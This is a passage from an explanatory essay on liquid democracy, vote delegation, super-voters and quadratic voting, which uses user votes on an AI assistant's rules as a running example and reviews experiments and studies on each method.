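| Right decisions if everyone votes | 71.7% | 83.2% |

A participant whose message is 55% accurate should therefore cast her own vote rather than delegate to someone whose message is 70% accurate. As with the star, the value of delegating depends on how much the expert's extra vote adds in close decisions, when other voters' information points the other way.

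Participants delegated two to three and a half times as often as the theory predicted, depending on the group size and the version of the experiment, but abstained at close to the predicted rate. Even when the messages they received were at least 65% accurate, non-experts delegated more than 37% of the time in groups of five and 27% in groups of fifteen, but abstained only 9% and 13% of the time.

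The effect on decisions is harder to establish. In most treatments, groups that could delegate did somewhat worse than if everyone had voted, while groups that could abstain did about as well or slightly better. None of these raw differences was statistically significant. The rules usually lead to the same decision (delegation matched universal voting in more than 70% of rounds), so few rounds could reveal a difference.

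Mooers and colleagues therefore used a bootstrap, which simulates new experiments by drawing repeatedly from the collected data. In each of 100,000 simulations, they drew participants at random, together with all the choices each had made, and put them into new groups. They looked only at decisions on which the rules disagreed. Having everyone vote was right more often than delegation in 70% of the simulated experiments with groups of five and 67% of those with groups of fifteen. It was right more often than abstention in only 44% and 31%, respectively.

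These percentages are weak evidence against delegation. Delegation still did better in nearly a third of the simulations, and simulating more elections doesn't add people to the original 300. For groups of five, having everyone vote beat delegation in 85% of simulations based on one version of the experiment and 55% of those based on the other. The evidence that people delegate too much is much stronger than the evidence that this led them to worse decisions.

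Over-delegation is risky because the possible losses are larger than the possible gains. If all the non-experts in a group of fifteen used the same wrong cut-off for delegating, they could lose more than six times what the best cut-off would gain them. Abstention is less risky because everyone who still votes has equal weight.

### Judging dots instead of percentages

The exact figures may have encouraged people to delegate. Someone who reads that her own message is 55% accurate and the expert's is 70% will naturally compare the two and forget the other voters. Outside a laboratory, people rarely know such numbers. Mooers and colleagues also wanted to include voters who are wrong more often than right, which is hard to do with stated percentages because anyone who knew she was usually wrong could vote for the other option.

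They recruited another 550 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw 300 moving dots for one second. A few moved together to the left or right, and the rest moved at random. Each participant said which way the coordinated dots had moved, then chose whether to vote on the group's answer or give up the vote. Half could give it up by delegating, and the other half by abstaining. The experts were the top fifth for accuracy over the previous 40 attempts, and the system again gave each delegated vote to one of them at random.

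The groups had 5, 15 or 125 members. In the smaller groups, 5% of the dots moved together, and experts were right 63% of the time and the others 58%. In the largest groups, only 3% of the dots moved together, and experts were right 59% of the time and the others 55.5%. Over all 120 attempts, roughly one participant in ten did worse than a coin toss.

About half of the participants delegated in every group size, while between a quarter and a third abstained. These rates can't be compared with a theoretical prediction, because nobody knows what participants believed about one another. Participants' accuracy poorly predicted whether they delegated, so delegation did little to remove the least accurate judgments from the vote. On average, participants estimated their own accuracy well but overestimated the experts' accuracy, which they put at about 70%.

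Having everyone vote gave the highest share of right answers at every size, from about 65% in groups of five to between 90% and 95% in the groups of 125. Abstention did almost as well. In a bootstrap on decisions where the rules disagreed, having everyone vote beat delegation in 87%, 97% and 95% of simulations for the three sizes. These results are more convincing than those from the coloured boxes, though there was only one group of 125 for each rule.

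Neither experiment explains why people delegate so readily. The gap between delegation and abstention remained after Mooers and colleagues allowed for what participants believed, so overestimating the experts doesn't account for it. They suspect that delegators compare themselves only with the expert and overlook how much information the group loses when many people delegate. Someone considering abstention has to think about who will vote instead, and therefore about the rest of the group.

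### When people choose their own delegates

In both experiments, the system correctly identified the experts and distributed the delegated votes among them at random. This favoured liquid democracy in some ways, because nobody could delegate to someone likeable but uninformed, and votes were unlikely to concentrate on one expert when there were several. But it also removed voters' choice of delegate, which is the point of liquid democracy.

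Berinsky and colleagues ran group experiments in which participants chose their own delegates, and concluded that the observed delegations met the conditions for their positive theoretical results. Their experiments therefore provide better evidence on whether people can find someone who knows more and whether too many pick the same person. Mooers and colleagues provide better evidence on whether people know when to delegate, which matters because a group could choose its delegates well and still lose accuracy by delegating too often.

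Expertise was also modest in both experiments by Mooers and colleagues. On drug interactions, the gap between a pharmacist and an average user is probably much wider than the gap between 63% and 58% on the dots. Mooers and colleagues calculate that in a group of five, if the expert were right 90% of the time and the others between 50% and 70%, delegation would do 14% better than having everyone vote. Abstention would match it to within 0.01%, because in either case the expert would practically decide alone.

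Delegation has a clearer advantage over abstention if some voters are partisans who support one side whatever the facts. Amrita Dhillon and her co-authors study this case in *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes* (2025). An uninformed person who abstains only removes her own vote, but if she delegates to an informed voter, she adds a vote that can help outweigh the partisans. On the medical question, some users might support the permissive rule however dangerous the answers were. Delegation would help the others outvote them, provided the delegates weren't partisans themselves.

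### Delegating compared with not voting at all

Supporters of delegation can object that it shouldn't be judged against a vote in which everyone takes part. In the invented case, 920,000 people didn't vote, and nobody proposes to force them. Without delegation, a user who ignores the question casts no vote.

The eleven-voter example shows when this objection succeeds. Suppose four of the ten ordinary voters don't want to study the question. They can stay away or delegate to the expert:

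| | All eleven vote | Four stay away | Four delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others are right two times in three | 89.6% | 85.6% | 81.6% |
| Others are right 55% of the time | 69.2% | 68.4% | 79.9% |

When the other voters know a fair amount, the group decides better if the four abstain than if they delegate, because their delegated votes let the expert overrule people whose combined judgment is better than hers. When the others know little, delegation works much better than abstaining and also beats having all eleven vote themselves. So the objection is right for small groups in which one person knows far more than the rest.

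The case for delegation is less persuasive as an argument about accuracy in a large public. If 80,000 independent voters each do slightly better than a coin toss, their majority is already very likely to be right about the warning texts. Another 920,000 delegated votes would add almost nothing, and could make the result less accurate if most of them went to a few delegates. Delegated votes would help mainly if the people who had voted shared a mistake that the delegates didn't.

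Voting also takes time, which the experiments of Mooers and colleagues left out because participants did not have to gather their own information. Ben Armstrong and Kate Larson (2021) included the burden of voting in their model and found that, in equilibrium, delegation does better than having everyone vote. But their model assumes that voters know how competent everyone is and make their choices one after another, which would be hard to arrange for a million users. Delegation also may not reach the people who have little time to vote. In the DAOs that Hall studied, the members most likely to delegate were those who had already voted often.

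### Questions without a correct answer

All these tests measure how often a group finds the right answer. Mooers and colleagues instead analysed a group of three whose members may want different things. Each of the two ordinary voters is equally likely to share the expert's aims or to want the opposite, and everyone knows what the expert wants. If both ordinary voters always delegate, each gets the outcome they want half the time, however well informed the expert is.

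Ordinary voters do better by delegating only when they share the expert's aims. If the expert is right 80% of the time about which option serves which aim, and ordinary voters are right 60% of the time, selective delegation gives each ordinary voter the outcome they want 56.4% of the time, compared with 55% if everyone votes. Abstaining when they share the expert's aims works equally well. If ordinary voters are right 70% of the time, they do slightly better when everyone votes (60%) than with selective delegation (59.3%).

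In this example, the expert can still know which option serves which aim. But users deciding how blunt an assistant should be can read a few sample answers and know what they prefer. A delegate then has little knowledge to contribute, so delegators should choose her for how closely her votes match the ones they would have cast, not for her accuracy on other questions. Researchers have looked at this match in the German Pirate Party, but a test with right answers cannot measure it.

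## How delegated power concentrates and what limits it

A user who delegates to someone who shares her taste in assistants has chosen well for herself, but she usually doesn't know how many other people have chosen the same delegate. A super-voter, a delegate with far more voting weight than other voters, can emerge even if every delegator had a good reason for their choice.

### Why votes gather in a few hands

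Popular delegates are easier to find. Someone looking for a pharmacist to vote on medical advice will probably find the one with five thousand delegators before the one with five, and may take the larger number as a recommendation. Li and Pournaras note that most systems show delegations while people are still making them. Google Votes, an internal trial of liquid democracy that Hardt and Lopes described in 2015, also showed voting and delegation activity to its participants.

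Li and Pournaras cite randomised experiments in which visible signs of popularity led people to add their own endorsements. But the existing experiments on liquid democracy did not vary whether people could see one another's delegations.

Chains of delegations also build up weight, even if delegators ignore popularity. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a model in which users join one at a time. Each new user delegates with probability d and otherwise votes. Delegators choose among the people who joined before them, with probability proportional to (1 + m)^γ, where m is the number of delegations a person already has. If γ is 0, delegators choose at random. If γ is 1, a person with nine delegations is ten times as likely to get the next one as a person with none.

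Suppose γ is 0, a thousand users have joined, and 300 of their votes end up with the same voter. A newcomer who delegates to someone at random has a 30% chance of picking one of those 300 people, in which case her vote also goes to that voter. Voters who hold more votes therefore gain new ones faster, even though newcomers don't consider how many votes anyone holds.

In this model the first user always votes. When t users have joined, the next one to join multiplies the first user's expected weight by 1 + d/t, so this weight grows roughly as tᵈ. With a million users, half of whom delegate, the first user can expect about 1,100 votes. If all 920,000 silent users in the invented case delegated, the first user could expect about 340,000.

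The model favours early arrivals, since nobody can delegate to a person who joins later. But Gölz and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies if people delegate only to someone more competent than themselves, with the most competent person taking the place of the first arrival.

### Why a share of the votes is a poor measure of power

Suppose seven people decide a question by simple majority, and two of them delegate their votes to a third. The delegate now casts three votes, and the other four people cast one each. Her power over the outcome is greater than her 43% share of the votes.

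The Banzhaf index measures a voter's power by counting how often she is decisive, meaning that changing her vote would change the result. The four single voters can vote yes or no in 16 combinations. The delegate decides the result unless all four agree, so she is decisive in 14 of the 16. A single voter is decisive only if the other six votes split three to three, which happens when the other three single voters all vote against the delegate. This occurs in 2 of the 16 ways the other four voters can vote. The delegate has three times as many votes as a single voter but is decisive seven times as often.

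The four voters who still cast one vote each have also lost power. When all seven voted directly, each was decisive in 20 of 64 combinations of the others' votes, or 31%. After the two delegations, each of the four is decisive in only 12.5%, though they had no say in those delegations.

A larger share of the votes can also bring no extra power. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with three voters who cast 5, 4 and 1 votes. If a proposal needs more than half of the votes, it passes only when the voter with five votes and at least one of the others support it, so the voter with four votes has no more power than the voter with one.

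The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as though voters tossed coins. Under that assumption, a delegate with a small share of the votes in a large electorate can have almost complete control. With 80,000 voters, the two sides would usually finish within a few hundred votes of each other, so a delegate with 1,000 votes, little more than 1% of the total, would be decisive more than 99.9% of the time. But the strict rule on medical advice won by 4,000 votes, and she couldn't have changed that result. Her power depends on how often real votes are close, which has to be measured from voting records.

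### Super-voters in the German Pirate Party

Kling and colleagues studied daily copies of the German Pirate Party's LiquidFeedback database from August 2010 to November 2013. Its 13,836 registered users cast 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals and made 14,964 delegations. Most voters received no delegations, while 38 had more than 100.

Delegates were unusually active members. The median delegate took part in 64 votes, compared with 8 for the median voter. Over time, delegations became more unequally distributed and less often mutual. Kling and colleagues describe a network that gradually shifted from friends delegating to each other toward ordinary members delegating to super-voters.

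Before the delegation began, delegators and their delegates had voted the same way 61% of the time on proposals that both had voted on, compared with 51% for random pairs of members. Kling and colleagues conclude that members did not choose delegates mainly for their political views.

This matters most for value questions. If a user delegates her vote on how blunt an AI should be to someone who disagreed with her on four out of ten earlier questions, she can't expect that person to vote as she would. The Pirates may have chosen delegates for their knowledge or diligence rather than for shared views. Some may have delegated only in policy areas where they agreed with the delegate more often than they did overall.

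Kling and colleagues compared super-voters' potential power with the power they exercised. A delegate had potential power over a proposal if her votes could decide the result, given how everyone else had voted. She exercised that power if the result would have been different without her votes. Suppose a proposal needs a simple majority and has 60 votes in favour and 50 against, and a delegate still has 20 votes to cast. She has potential power because she could defeat the proposal, but she exercises it only if she votes against.

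Potential power grew roughly in line with voting weight. The Banzhaf index and the related Shapley index both underestimated the super-voters' potential power. Both indices assume that members are as likely to reject a proposal as to support it, but the Pirates supported about 71% of proposals on average. That is close to the two-thirds of the vote that proposals typically needed, so many results were near the threshold, where a large block of votes matters most. Kling and colleagues got better predictions from a version of the Shapley index that included this tendency to approve. A developer with a record of earlier votes could use the same method to estimate a delegate's power.

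On average, super-voters reversed the result in only about one of every three votes they could have decided. When Kling and colleagues removed all delegated votes from the count, 84.9% of the results stayed the same.

Members also voted differently once they had many delegations. Before receiving them, future super-voters were no more likely to support proposals than anyone else. Afterwards they supported more proposals and agreed with the majority more often. In a model fitted to the data, the approval rate is 69% for a voter with a weight of 1 and 76% for one with a weight of 100. Kling and colleagues suspect social pressure, because votes were public and a super-voter's "no" could defeat a proposal on its own.

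### Why the super-voters' restraint does not settle the objection

That super-voters reversed only about a third of the results they could decide is weak evidence of restraint. A delegate who can decide a vote reverses the result only if she opposes the side that would have won without her. If she voted by coin toss, she would do so half the time. The super-voters sided with the other voters about two-thirds of the time, as members who shared most of their party's views would do without holding back.

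If delegated votes changed the outcome of 15.1% of all 6,517 proposals, they changed about 980 outcomes. The delegated votes belonged to real members, so this doesn't make those outcomes wrong. The comparison also assumes that no delegator would have voted if they couldn't delegate, but some surely would have.

Kling and colleagues think that super-voters helped the party by preventing stagnation. As members gained experience, they became more critical, and the share of proposals they supported in their own votes fell from about 80% to below 50%. When the votes that delegates cast for them are included, the share settled at about 70%. Without delegates, few proposals would have reached two-thirds support. Another reading is that super-voters passed proposals that the most experienced direct voters were rejecting. Whether that counts as stability or a problem depends on how good the proposals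 were, which the data can't show.

Kling and colleagues see no reason to assume that super-voters will keep behaving well. They attribute past good behaviour partly to public votes and to the risk that delegators will recall their delegations. A platform with secret ballots would lose some of that protection. Gölz and colleagues add that super-voters may attract bribes or settle decisions among themselves in private.

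The super-voters' restraint did not reassure the party's members. According to Gölz and colleagues, the magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that one super-voter's "vote was like a decree", although he held no party office. Kling and colleagues describe a debate about whether the system was still democratic, after which many users became inactive. An AI developer that wanted users to accept its rules would have to worry about similar reactions even if its super-voters behaved perfectly.

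### Wealth, turnout and delegation in DAOs

Pirate Party members all started with one vote, so delegation explains why some cast hundreds. In DAOs, delegation is only one possible explanation for why some members have more voting power than others. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022) points out that holders can trade their tokens, so anyone with enough money can buy voting power without being delegated any votes.

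*The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) notes that in most DAOs, unlike most forms of liquid democracy, delegates can't pass on the votes they receive. Chains of delegation therefore play little part in concentrating power there. If a few delegates dominate a DAO, the likely reasons are popularity, wealth and low turnout.

In the 18 DAOs that Hall and Miyazaki studied in a 2024 Stanford working paper, delegates voted on only about a third of proposals on average. About 17% of all tokens were delegated, and these were concentrated among a few popular delegates. But Hall argues in his summary that even the most powerful delegates usually held a fairly small fraction of all tokens in circulation. They cast a large share of the votes mainly because so many other tokens were not used to vote.

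This conclusion is convenient for the crypto investor that Hall advises, but the arithmetic behind it is sound. Suppose a DAO has a million tokens. One delegate owns 10,000 of them, and other holders have delegated 40,000 more to her. If turnout is low, everyone else together casts 50,000:

| | Tokens she casts | Tokens cast in total | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own tokens, full turnout | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |
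| With delegations, full turnout | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 5% |
| Her own tokens, low turnout | 10,000 | 60,000 | 17% |
| With delegations, low turnout | 50,000 | 100,000 | 50% |

Abolishing delegation would cut her share from 50% to 17%, while full turnout would cut it to 5%. When delegates miss votes, the tokens they hold for others go unused, which gives even more influence to the delegates who do vote. If the AI developer gave each person one vote, differences in wealth would not affect voting power, but the absence of the 920,000 users who don't take part would still increase the influence of those who do.

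Some of the clustering also reflects good judgment by token holders. Hall reports that delegates who voted more often received more tokens. *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd?*, a study of the lending platform MakerDAO, found that token holders could tell what delegates were doing and rewarded those who acted in their interest. Spreading votes evenly across all delegates would take votes away from some who had earned them.

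Hall reports that participation rose substantially in DAOs that built online hubs where members could find a delegate. The new delegators could dilute the power of existing delegates or add to it, depending on whom they choose. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) cites a review that found that delegation without limits can make power more centralised even as it raises turnout.

### Letting the system choose between two delegates

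Gölz and colleagues propose that people who would trust either of two delegates should name both. The system then chooses one for each delegator to keep the largest voting weight as low as possible. In their model, a simple rule does this well. The system follows both chains of delegation to the people who will vote, and gives the delegator's vote to whichever of them has fewer votes so far.

If each person who delegates names one delegate, with no bias toward popular users, the largest voting weight grows at least as fast as some power of the number of users, t. If each names two, it grows only as log₂(log t) plus a constant, where the inner log is natural. For a million users, log₂(log t) is less than 4. The constant doesn't grow with the number of users, but it can be larger than that. For example, if 92% of users delegate, those who vote must cast an average of 12.5 votes each.

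Two choices make such a difference because a heavy voter can gain only if both lead to heavy voters. Suppose voters with large weights hold a tenth of all votes. A delegator who names one person at random has a 10% chance of adding to one of those weights. If she names two, both choices lead to heavy voters only 1% of the time. Even heavier voters hold a smaller share of the votes, and the chance that both choices lead to them is the square of that share, so very large weights become extremely rare.

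The benefit comes from how the system chooses between the two names. Picking one at random would give the same result as having a single delegate, as long as popularity had no influence.

Gölz and colleagues also ran simulations with up to 5,000 users. Two choices still helped almost as much when γ was 1. A third choice added little, and much of the benefit remained when only some delegators named two people. With γ at 2, the method failed because nearly 99% of delegators named the heaviest voter twice, which left the system nothing to choose between. Gölz and colleagues consider such extreme concentration unrealistic, but they couldn't check the model against the Pirate Party's records because privacy rules prevented the party from sharing them.

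The method asks people to name two delegates they trust, so someone who slightly prefers one pharmacist may get the other because the first is popular. It can't help with people who trust only one delegate. Requiring a second name wouldn't solve this, since they could add a celebrity who was unlikely to receive their vote.

The program that assigns the votes would also have considerable power, and users might suspect the developer of steering votes towards the rule it wanted. Gölz and colleagues suggest assigning all delegations before anyone votes, so that the program can't base its assignments on how delegates voted. Delegators who dislike their assigned delegate could still vote themselves. But a developer can often predict a delegate's vote from her past statements, so it would probably also have to let outsiders check the program.

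### Caps on voting weight and limits on chains

A developer could forbid anyone to cast more than a set number of votes, such as 1,000. Work by Chatterjee and colleagues suggests that limiting each delegate's weight can protect a group's accuracy on common-interest questions. But the developer would need to decide what happens to the 1,001st vote. It could pass to a second-choice delegate or return to the delegator, who may not want to study the question. The developer would also have to count an AI model that serves many delegators as a single delegate.

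Behrens and the other developers of LiquidFeedback object that people can get around a cap by copying. A popular pharmacist could announce how she will vote, and the users who would have delegated to her could vote the same way themselves. Gölz and colleagues accept this argument and conclude that caps would leave super-voters in place and only make their power harder to see.

This seems too pessimistic. Copying a ballot takes some effort each time, and many people delegate to avoid that. A cap would probably reduce the pharmacist's influence, but partly by reducing turnout. The people who kept following her would also be the most committed, and nobody could count them.

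Limiting the length of delegation chains might concentrate power instead of dispersing it. Grossi and Nitsche calculate that if a delegation applies only when the delegator doesn't vote, and everyone votes half the time, a delegate at the end of a single chain of 10,000 people can expect to cast only about 2 votes. If the same 10,000 people delegate to her directly, she can expect to cast 5,001. If a developer discouraged chains, users might skip the friend they trust and delegate directly to someone famous, who would then have more dependable power.

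Nitsche helped to build LiquidFeedback, which allows chains of any length. The single chain is an extreme case. Suppose instead that 100 people delegate to someone and each of them has 100 delegators of their own. She can expect 2,551 votes if the others vote for themselves half the time, and 9,901 if they do so only 1% of the time. In the Pirate Party, where the median voter took part in 8 votes over the whole period, turnout was probably closer to 1% for many members. Grossi and Nitsche are right that direct delegations contribute most, but chains can still add thousands of votes if people seldom vote for themselves.

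### Making popular delegates less visible

Hall recommends that delegation hubs stop sorting delegates by the number of tokens they already have, because that order encourages members to pick those at the top. The change is easy to make and leaves people free to choose any delegate. But he offers it as advice, not as a tested result. It also removes some useful information, since the delegates with the most tokens tend to vote more often. A developer could instead sort the list by how often delegates vote, or show it in random order and let users search by topic.

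Li and Pournaras go further and hide all delegations until the count. Each person submits encrypted choices. The software splits the key to each submission into shares and gives them to committee members, who release them after voting closes. Once enough members have released their shares, anyone can decrypt the submissions and check the result. People can resubmit until the deadline, and only their last submission counts.

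No large system seals delegations in this way, so Li and Pournaras tested the idea by simulation. They used the ballots and survey answers of 222 residents of Aarau, Switzerland, who had voted directly on how to spend part of the city's budget. In the simulation, the less expert half delegated to the most expert tenth and tended to choose people close to them in age, district and politics. When delegations were public, popularity also raised a delegate's chance of being chosen, much as γ does in the model of Gölz and colleagues.

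The most popular delegate received 14% of first-choice delegations when delegations were sealed, and 64% when they were public and herding was strong. In a separate simulation of 150 voters that allowed delegation chains, one person ended up with nearly all the voting power when delegations were public, while the largest share was about 24% when they were sealed.

These figures show how much damage herding could do, but not that sealing would prevent it, because the simulation assumes that sealing removes herding completely. Delegates could still campaign and claim to have thousands of supporters, even though nobody could verify it, and voters would still know which delegates were famous. Nobody has measured how strong herding is in a real delegation network. Li and Pournaras took their range of values from other kinds of online network.

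Sealing also made the simulated votes less vulnerable to absent delegates. When the most popular 30% of delegates failed to vote and nobody had a back-up, sealed delegation lost 26% of votes, about half the share that public delegation lost under strong herding. The rest of the improvement that Li and Pournaras report came from fallback ballots, which would also work with public delegation.

The committee creates a new risk, because enough dishonest members could open the submissions early. Secrecy also ends when the votes are counted, so an employer can still find out afterwards whether someone delegated as instructed. Because the delegations are then public, everyone enters the next vote knowing which delegates were most popular in the last one.

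Sealing also weakens representation, because delegates can't consult delegators whose identities they don't know. In the Aarau simulation, Li and Pournaras measured how closely each result matched the one that all 222 residents would have reached by voting. When the less expert half didn't vote, the score was 0.847. When they all delegated and the delegates voted according to their own preferences, it fell to 0.825, partly because the delegates were older and gave few points to some projects that the delegators liked. When delegates instead cast the average of their delegators' ballots, the score rose to 0.908, but sealing denies delegates the information they would need to do this.

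## How quadratic voting turns a budget into a measure of intensity

Delegation doesn't show how much the delegator cares. Quadratic voting tries to capture this through the price of votes. The reasoning is easiest to follow in the original version, where people pay with money.

### Why the price is a square

Suppose casting v votes on the medical question costs v² dollars in total. The first vote costs $1, the second $3, and the next four $5, $7, $9 and $11. Suppose also that each extra vote has a 1% chance of changing the result.

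A patient who would pay $1,000 to get the permissive rule values each vote at $10. She buys five votes and stops, because the sixth would cost $11. A user who would pay $200 to get the strict rule values each vote at $2 and buys one. Measured in dollars, the patient cares five times as much, and she casts five times as many votes.

Let u be what a voter would pay for her preferred result and p the chance that one more vote decides it. Another vote is worth pu to her. Since v votes cost v², the marginal cost of a vote is 2v. She stops buying when 2v = pu, so v = pu/2. If p is the same for everyone, each side's vote total is proportional to the combined amount its supporters would pay, so the option with the higher total value wins.

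If votes instead sold at a constant price of $5, the $200 user would buy none. The patient would expect to gain $5 on every vote, so she would keep buying until she ran out of money or had bought so many that another was unlikely to matter. A few people with strong feelings or a lot of money would decide the question.

If the price rises too steeply, votes instead understate how much more some people care than others. When v votes cost v³ dollars, the patient buys two votes and the other user still buys one. For a price of vᵏ, votes are proportional to u to the power 1/(k−1). The person who cares most dominates as k falls towards 1, while a growing k brings the result closer to majority rule because everyone who votes buys nearly the same number. Only k = 2 makes votes proportional to value, which is the core of Lalley and Weyl's case for the quadratic price.

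### Thirty people against seventy

Suppose a hundred users vote on the medical question with credits. Seventy mildly prefer the strict rule and spend 4 credits each on 2 votes. Thirty strongly prefer the permissive rule and spend 36 credits each on 6 votes. The permissive rule wins by 180 votes to 140. If the thirty cared less and spent 16 credits each, they would cast 4 votes each and lose by 140 votes to 120.

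| | The seventy, at 4 credits each | The thirty, at 36 credits each | The thirty, at 16 credits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Quadratic price | 140 | 180 | 120 |
| Linear price (1 credit per vote) | 280 | 1,080 | 480 |

With one vote each, the thirty lose however much they care. With linear credits, they win in both cases.

If votes are proportional to intensity, someone who casts 6 votes cares three times as much as someone who casts 2. Thirty people who care three times as much outweigh seventy who care mildly (90 to 70), but thirty who care twice as much don't (60 to 70). The quadratic count gives the higher-value result in both cases. The linear count weights the thirty as if they cared nine times as much in the first case and four times as much in the second.

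The table holds spending fixed to show the effect of the counting rule alone. A linear price would also change how people spend, because it gives them a reason to put their whole budget on one question.

### What Lalley and Weyl proved

The derivation above takes a shortcut by assuming that every voter has the same chance of being decisive. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, asked whether the conclusion survives when voters work out that chance for themselves. They made these assumptions:

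- There are two options, and people pay for votes with money that is worth the same to everyone.
- Each person's value for the result is an independent draw from the same distribution. People know the distribution and their own value, but not anyone else's.
- Values have an upper and a lower limit, and there is some chance of drawing a value close to either.
- Each person acts alone and tries to get the best outcome for herself.
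- Near a tie, the result shifts smoothly from one option to the other, as it might if a close vote could lead to a recount.

Lalley and Weyl measured inefficiency from 0 (the option with the higher total value always wins) to 1 (it always loses). They proved that in every symmetric equilibrium, where people who place the same value on the outcome buy the same number of votes, expected inefficiency approaches zero as the electorate grows.

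They also found that the shortcut is false, but nearly true for most voters. If the two sides are evenly balanced on average, people buy votes almost exactly in proportion to how much they value the outcome. The number each person buys is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the electorate's size, so in an electorate ten thousand times larger, each person buys about a tenth as many votes.

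If one side has the higher average value, most people still buy votes in proportion to their values, but in equilibrium the winning side's margin stays near a fixed number of votes however large the electorate is. If the margin were smaller, many people on the losing side would find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to reverse the result alone. If it were much larger, nobody could profitably reverse it, so votes would be almost pointless and the winning side would buy fewer. When the outcome switches sharply enough from one option to the other, the margin settles where only someone whose value is at the very end of the range would buy enough votes to overturn it.

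Lalley and Weyl call such a person an extremist. The chance that the electorate contains one is inversely proportional to its size, so a group of a million is about a tenth as likely to have one as a group of 100,000. The result can therefore be efficient on average even though an extremist could occasionally defeat everyone else.

Goodman and Porter (2021), in *Will quadratic voting produce optimal public policy?*, object that the theorem's efficiency claims require all voters to have common knowledge of the chance that any one of them will be decisive. Suppose the $200 user has read a misleading poll and thinks each vote has a 5% chance of changing the result. He values each vote at $10 and buys five, the same number as the patient, so his ballot reflects his mistaken belief about the odds as well as his feelings about the rule.

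### Replacing money with equal credits

In Weyl (2013), *Quadratic Vote Buying*, the money each voter pays goes back to the other voters. If the hundred users had paid in dollars, the seventy would have spent $4 each and the thirty $36 each. Each person would then receive the average of what the other 99 paid. The thirty would win the vote and partly compensate the seventy, with each of the thirty paying about $22.60 on net and each of the seventy gaining about $9.70.

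Most people would still object to selling votes on how an AI system behaves. A wealthy user could outspend the patient without caring more than she does, because $1,000 means less to him. Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos therefore suggested giving everyone the same number of credits to spend across several referendums. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) formalised a version for choices among any number of options, in which people can also vote against an option. Someone who casts four votes for one option, three against another and one for a third spends 16 + 9 + 1 = 26 credits.

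Giving voters equal credits removes the advantage of wealth, but it also changes what the ballot measures. People who buy votes with money give up other things they could have bought, so each purchase shows how much the result matters to them compared with everything else. Voice credits have no other use, so a voter spends all of them and decides only how to divide them among the listed questions.

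Suppose she has B credits and her votes are equally likely to matter on every question. The division that does most for her gives question j

vⱼ = √B × uⱼ / √(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²)

votes, where uⱼ is how much she cares about question j. With 100 credits, a patient whose values are 800 for the medical question, 600 for the one about politics and 0 for the one about pictures casts 8 votes, 6 votes and none. A user whose values are 8, 6 and 0 casts exactly the same ballot, though he cares a hundredth as much about everything. Multiplying all of someone's values by the same number changes nothing, so voice credits measure only relative intensity. If a voter thinks the political question is closer than the medical one, she will also move some credits there, and her ballot will show a mixture of what she cares about and what she expects others to do.

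If a ballot has only one two-option question, the credits don't measure intensity. Anyone with a slight preference spends her whole budget on it, and the result is the same as if each person had one vote. A developer that wanted to know how strongly people feel about medical advice would have to include other questions on the same ballot.

This also weakens an argument that Georgescu and colleagues take from earlier work on the money version. There, each person spends less as the electorate grows, so even a small fixed budget would eventually be enough. They infer that the efficiency results carry over to fixed budgets in large groups. But people spend less money because they have better uses for it. In Georgescu and colleagues' model, credits have no other use, so voters have no reason to spend less.

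### How the list of questions changes the result

Because people divide a fixed budget, the result on one question depends on which other questions are on the list. Suppose each of the hundred users has 100 credits. The thirty care only about medical advice and spend all their credits on it, which gives them 10 votes each, or 300 altogether. The seventy care equally about every listed question and split their credits evenly.

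| Questions on the list | Votes for the strict rule | Votes for the permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 |
| 4 | 350 | 300 |
| 5 | 313 | 300 |
| 6 | 286 | 300 |

Adding a sixth question reverses the result on medical advice, even though nobody has changed their mind about it. A developer that favoured the permissive rule could add questions that appeal to the majority, to draw some of their credits away from medical advice. One that favoured the strict rule could do the same to patients by adding questions they also care about, such as how the assistant should discuss a diagnosis.

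The developer chose which issues medical advice was compared with, and a different list would have been just as legitimate. This weakens the defense that someone could offer for the method, that medical advice should count for less when the seventy have more things to care about because it matters less to them by comparison.

Ford worries that special interests could deliberately draw the public's credits towards a scandal or a divisive moral issue, then win a less exciting vote that they care about more. In an ordinary referendum, a distracted voter can still vote against them, but with voice credits she may have none left. Ford also points out that someone who doesn't realise how much a question affects him will spend too little on it. For this reason, even patients might spend few credits on a question about how long an assistant stores medical conversations.

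Ford suggests choosing the agenda through a separate vote, based on quadratic voting, in which people select perhaps ten broad topics, followed by similar votes on the subtopics. This would give the public some control over the agenda, but someone would still have to write the candidate topics, and voters would need time for another round.

The list of options within a question can also affect the result. Georgescu and colleagues prove that adding a near-copy of a losing option doesn't change the winner if nobody changes their votes on the original options. But a voter who has already spent their whole budget can't support the near-copy without taking votes from something else. Georgescu and colleagues also find that quadratic voting sometimes rewards people for giving more votes to a compromise than to their favourite. If the developer added a middle rule on medical advice, a patient might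 have to vote this way to keep the strict rule from winning.

### Comparing people and treating them equally

Adding up intensities means comparing one person's feelings with another's, and economists have long doubted that this is possible. The money version of quadratic voting measures intensity by what people would pay, which depends on their wealth. Lalley and Weyl say they chose total welfare as their goal because economists have studied it most, but they acknowledge other possible goals, many of them concerned with distribution.

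Because every voter gets the same number of credits, everyone's concerns across the whole list carry the same total weight, no matter who feels more strongly overall. This is a poor measure for someone who depends on the assistant every day and has a great deal at stake in all three questions, since her ballot counts for no more than that of a user who hardly cares about any of them.

However, giving each person one vote per question also assumes that everyone with a preference cares equally about every question. It is less implausible that people care equally about a long and varied list as a whole. This argument is much weaker when the list is short and one group has a stake in all of it.

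Another objection is that quadratic voting seems to violate the principle that each citizen counts equally. In the worked example, a patient casts six votes on medical advice, while someone on the other side casts two. Ford's picture of voting power as a liquid suggests an answer. Everyone starts with the same amount and can divide it among issues as they like, so a patient who uses more on medicine has less for everything else.

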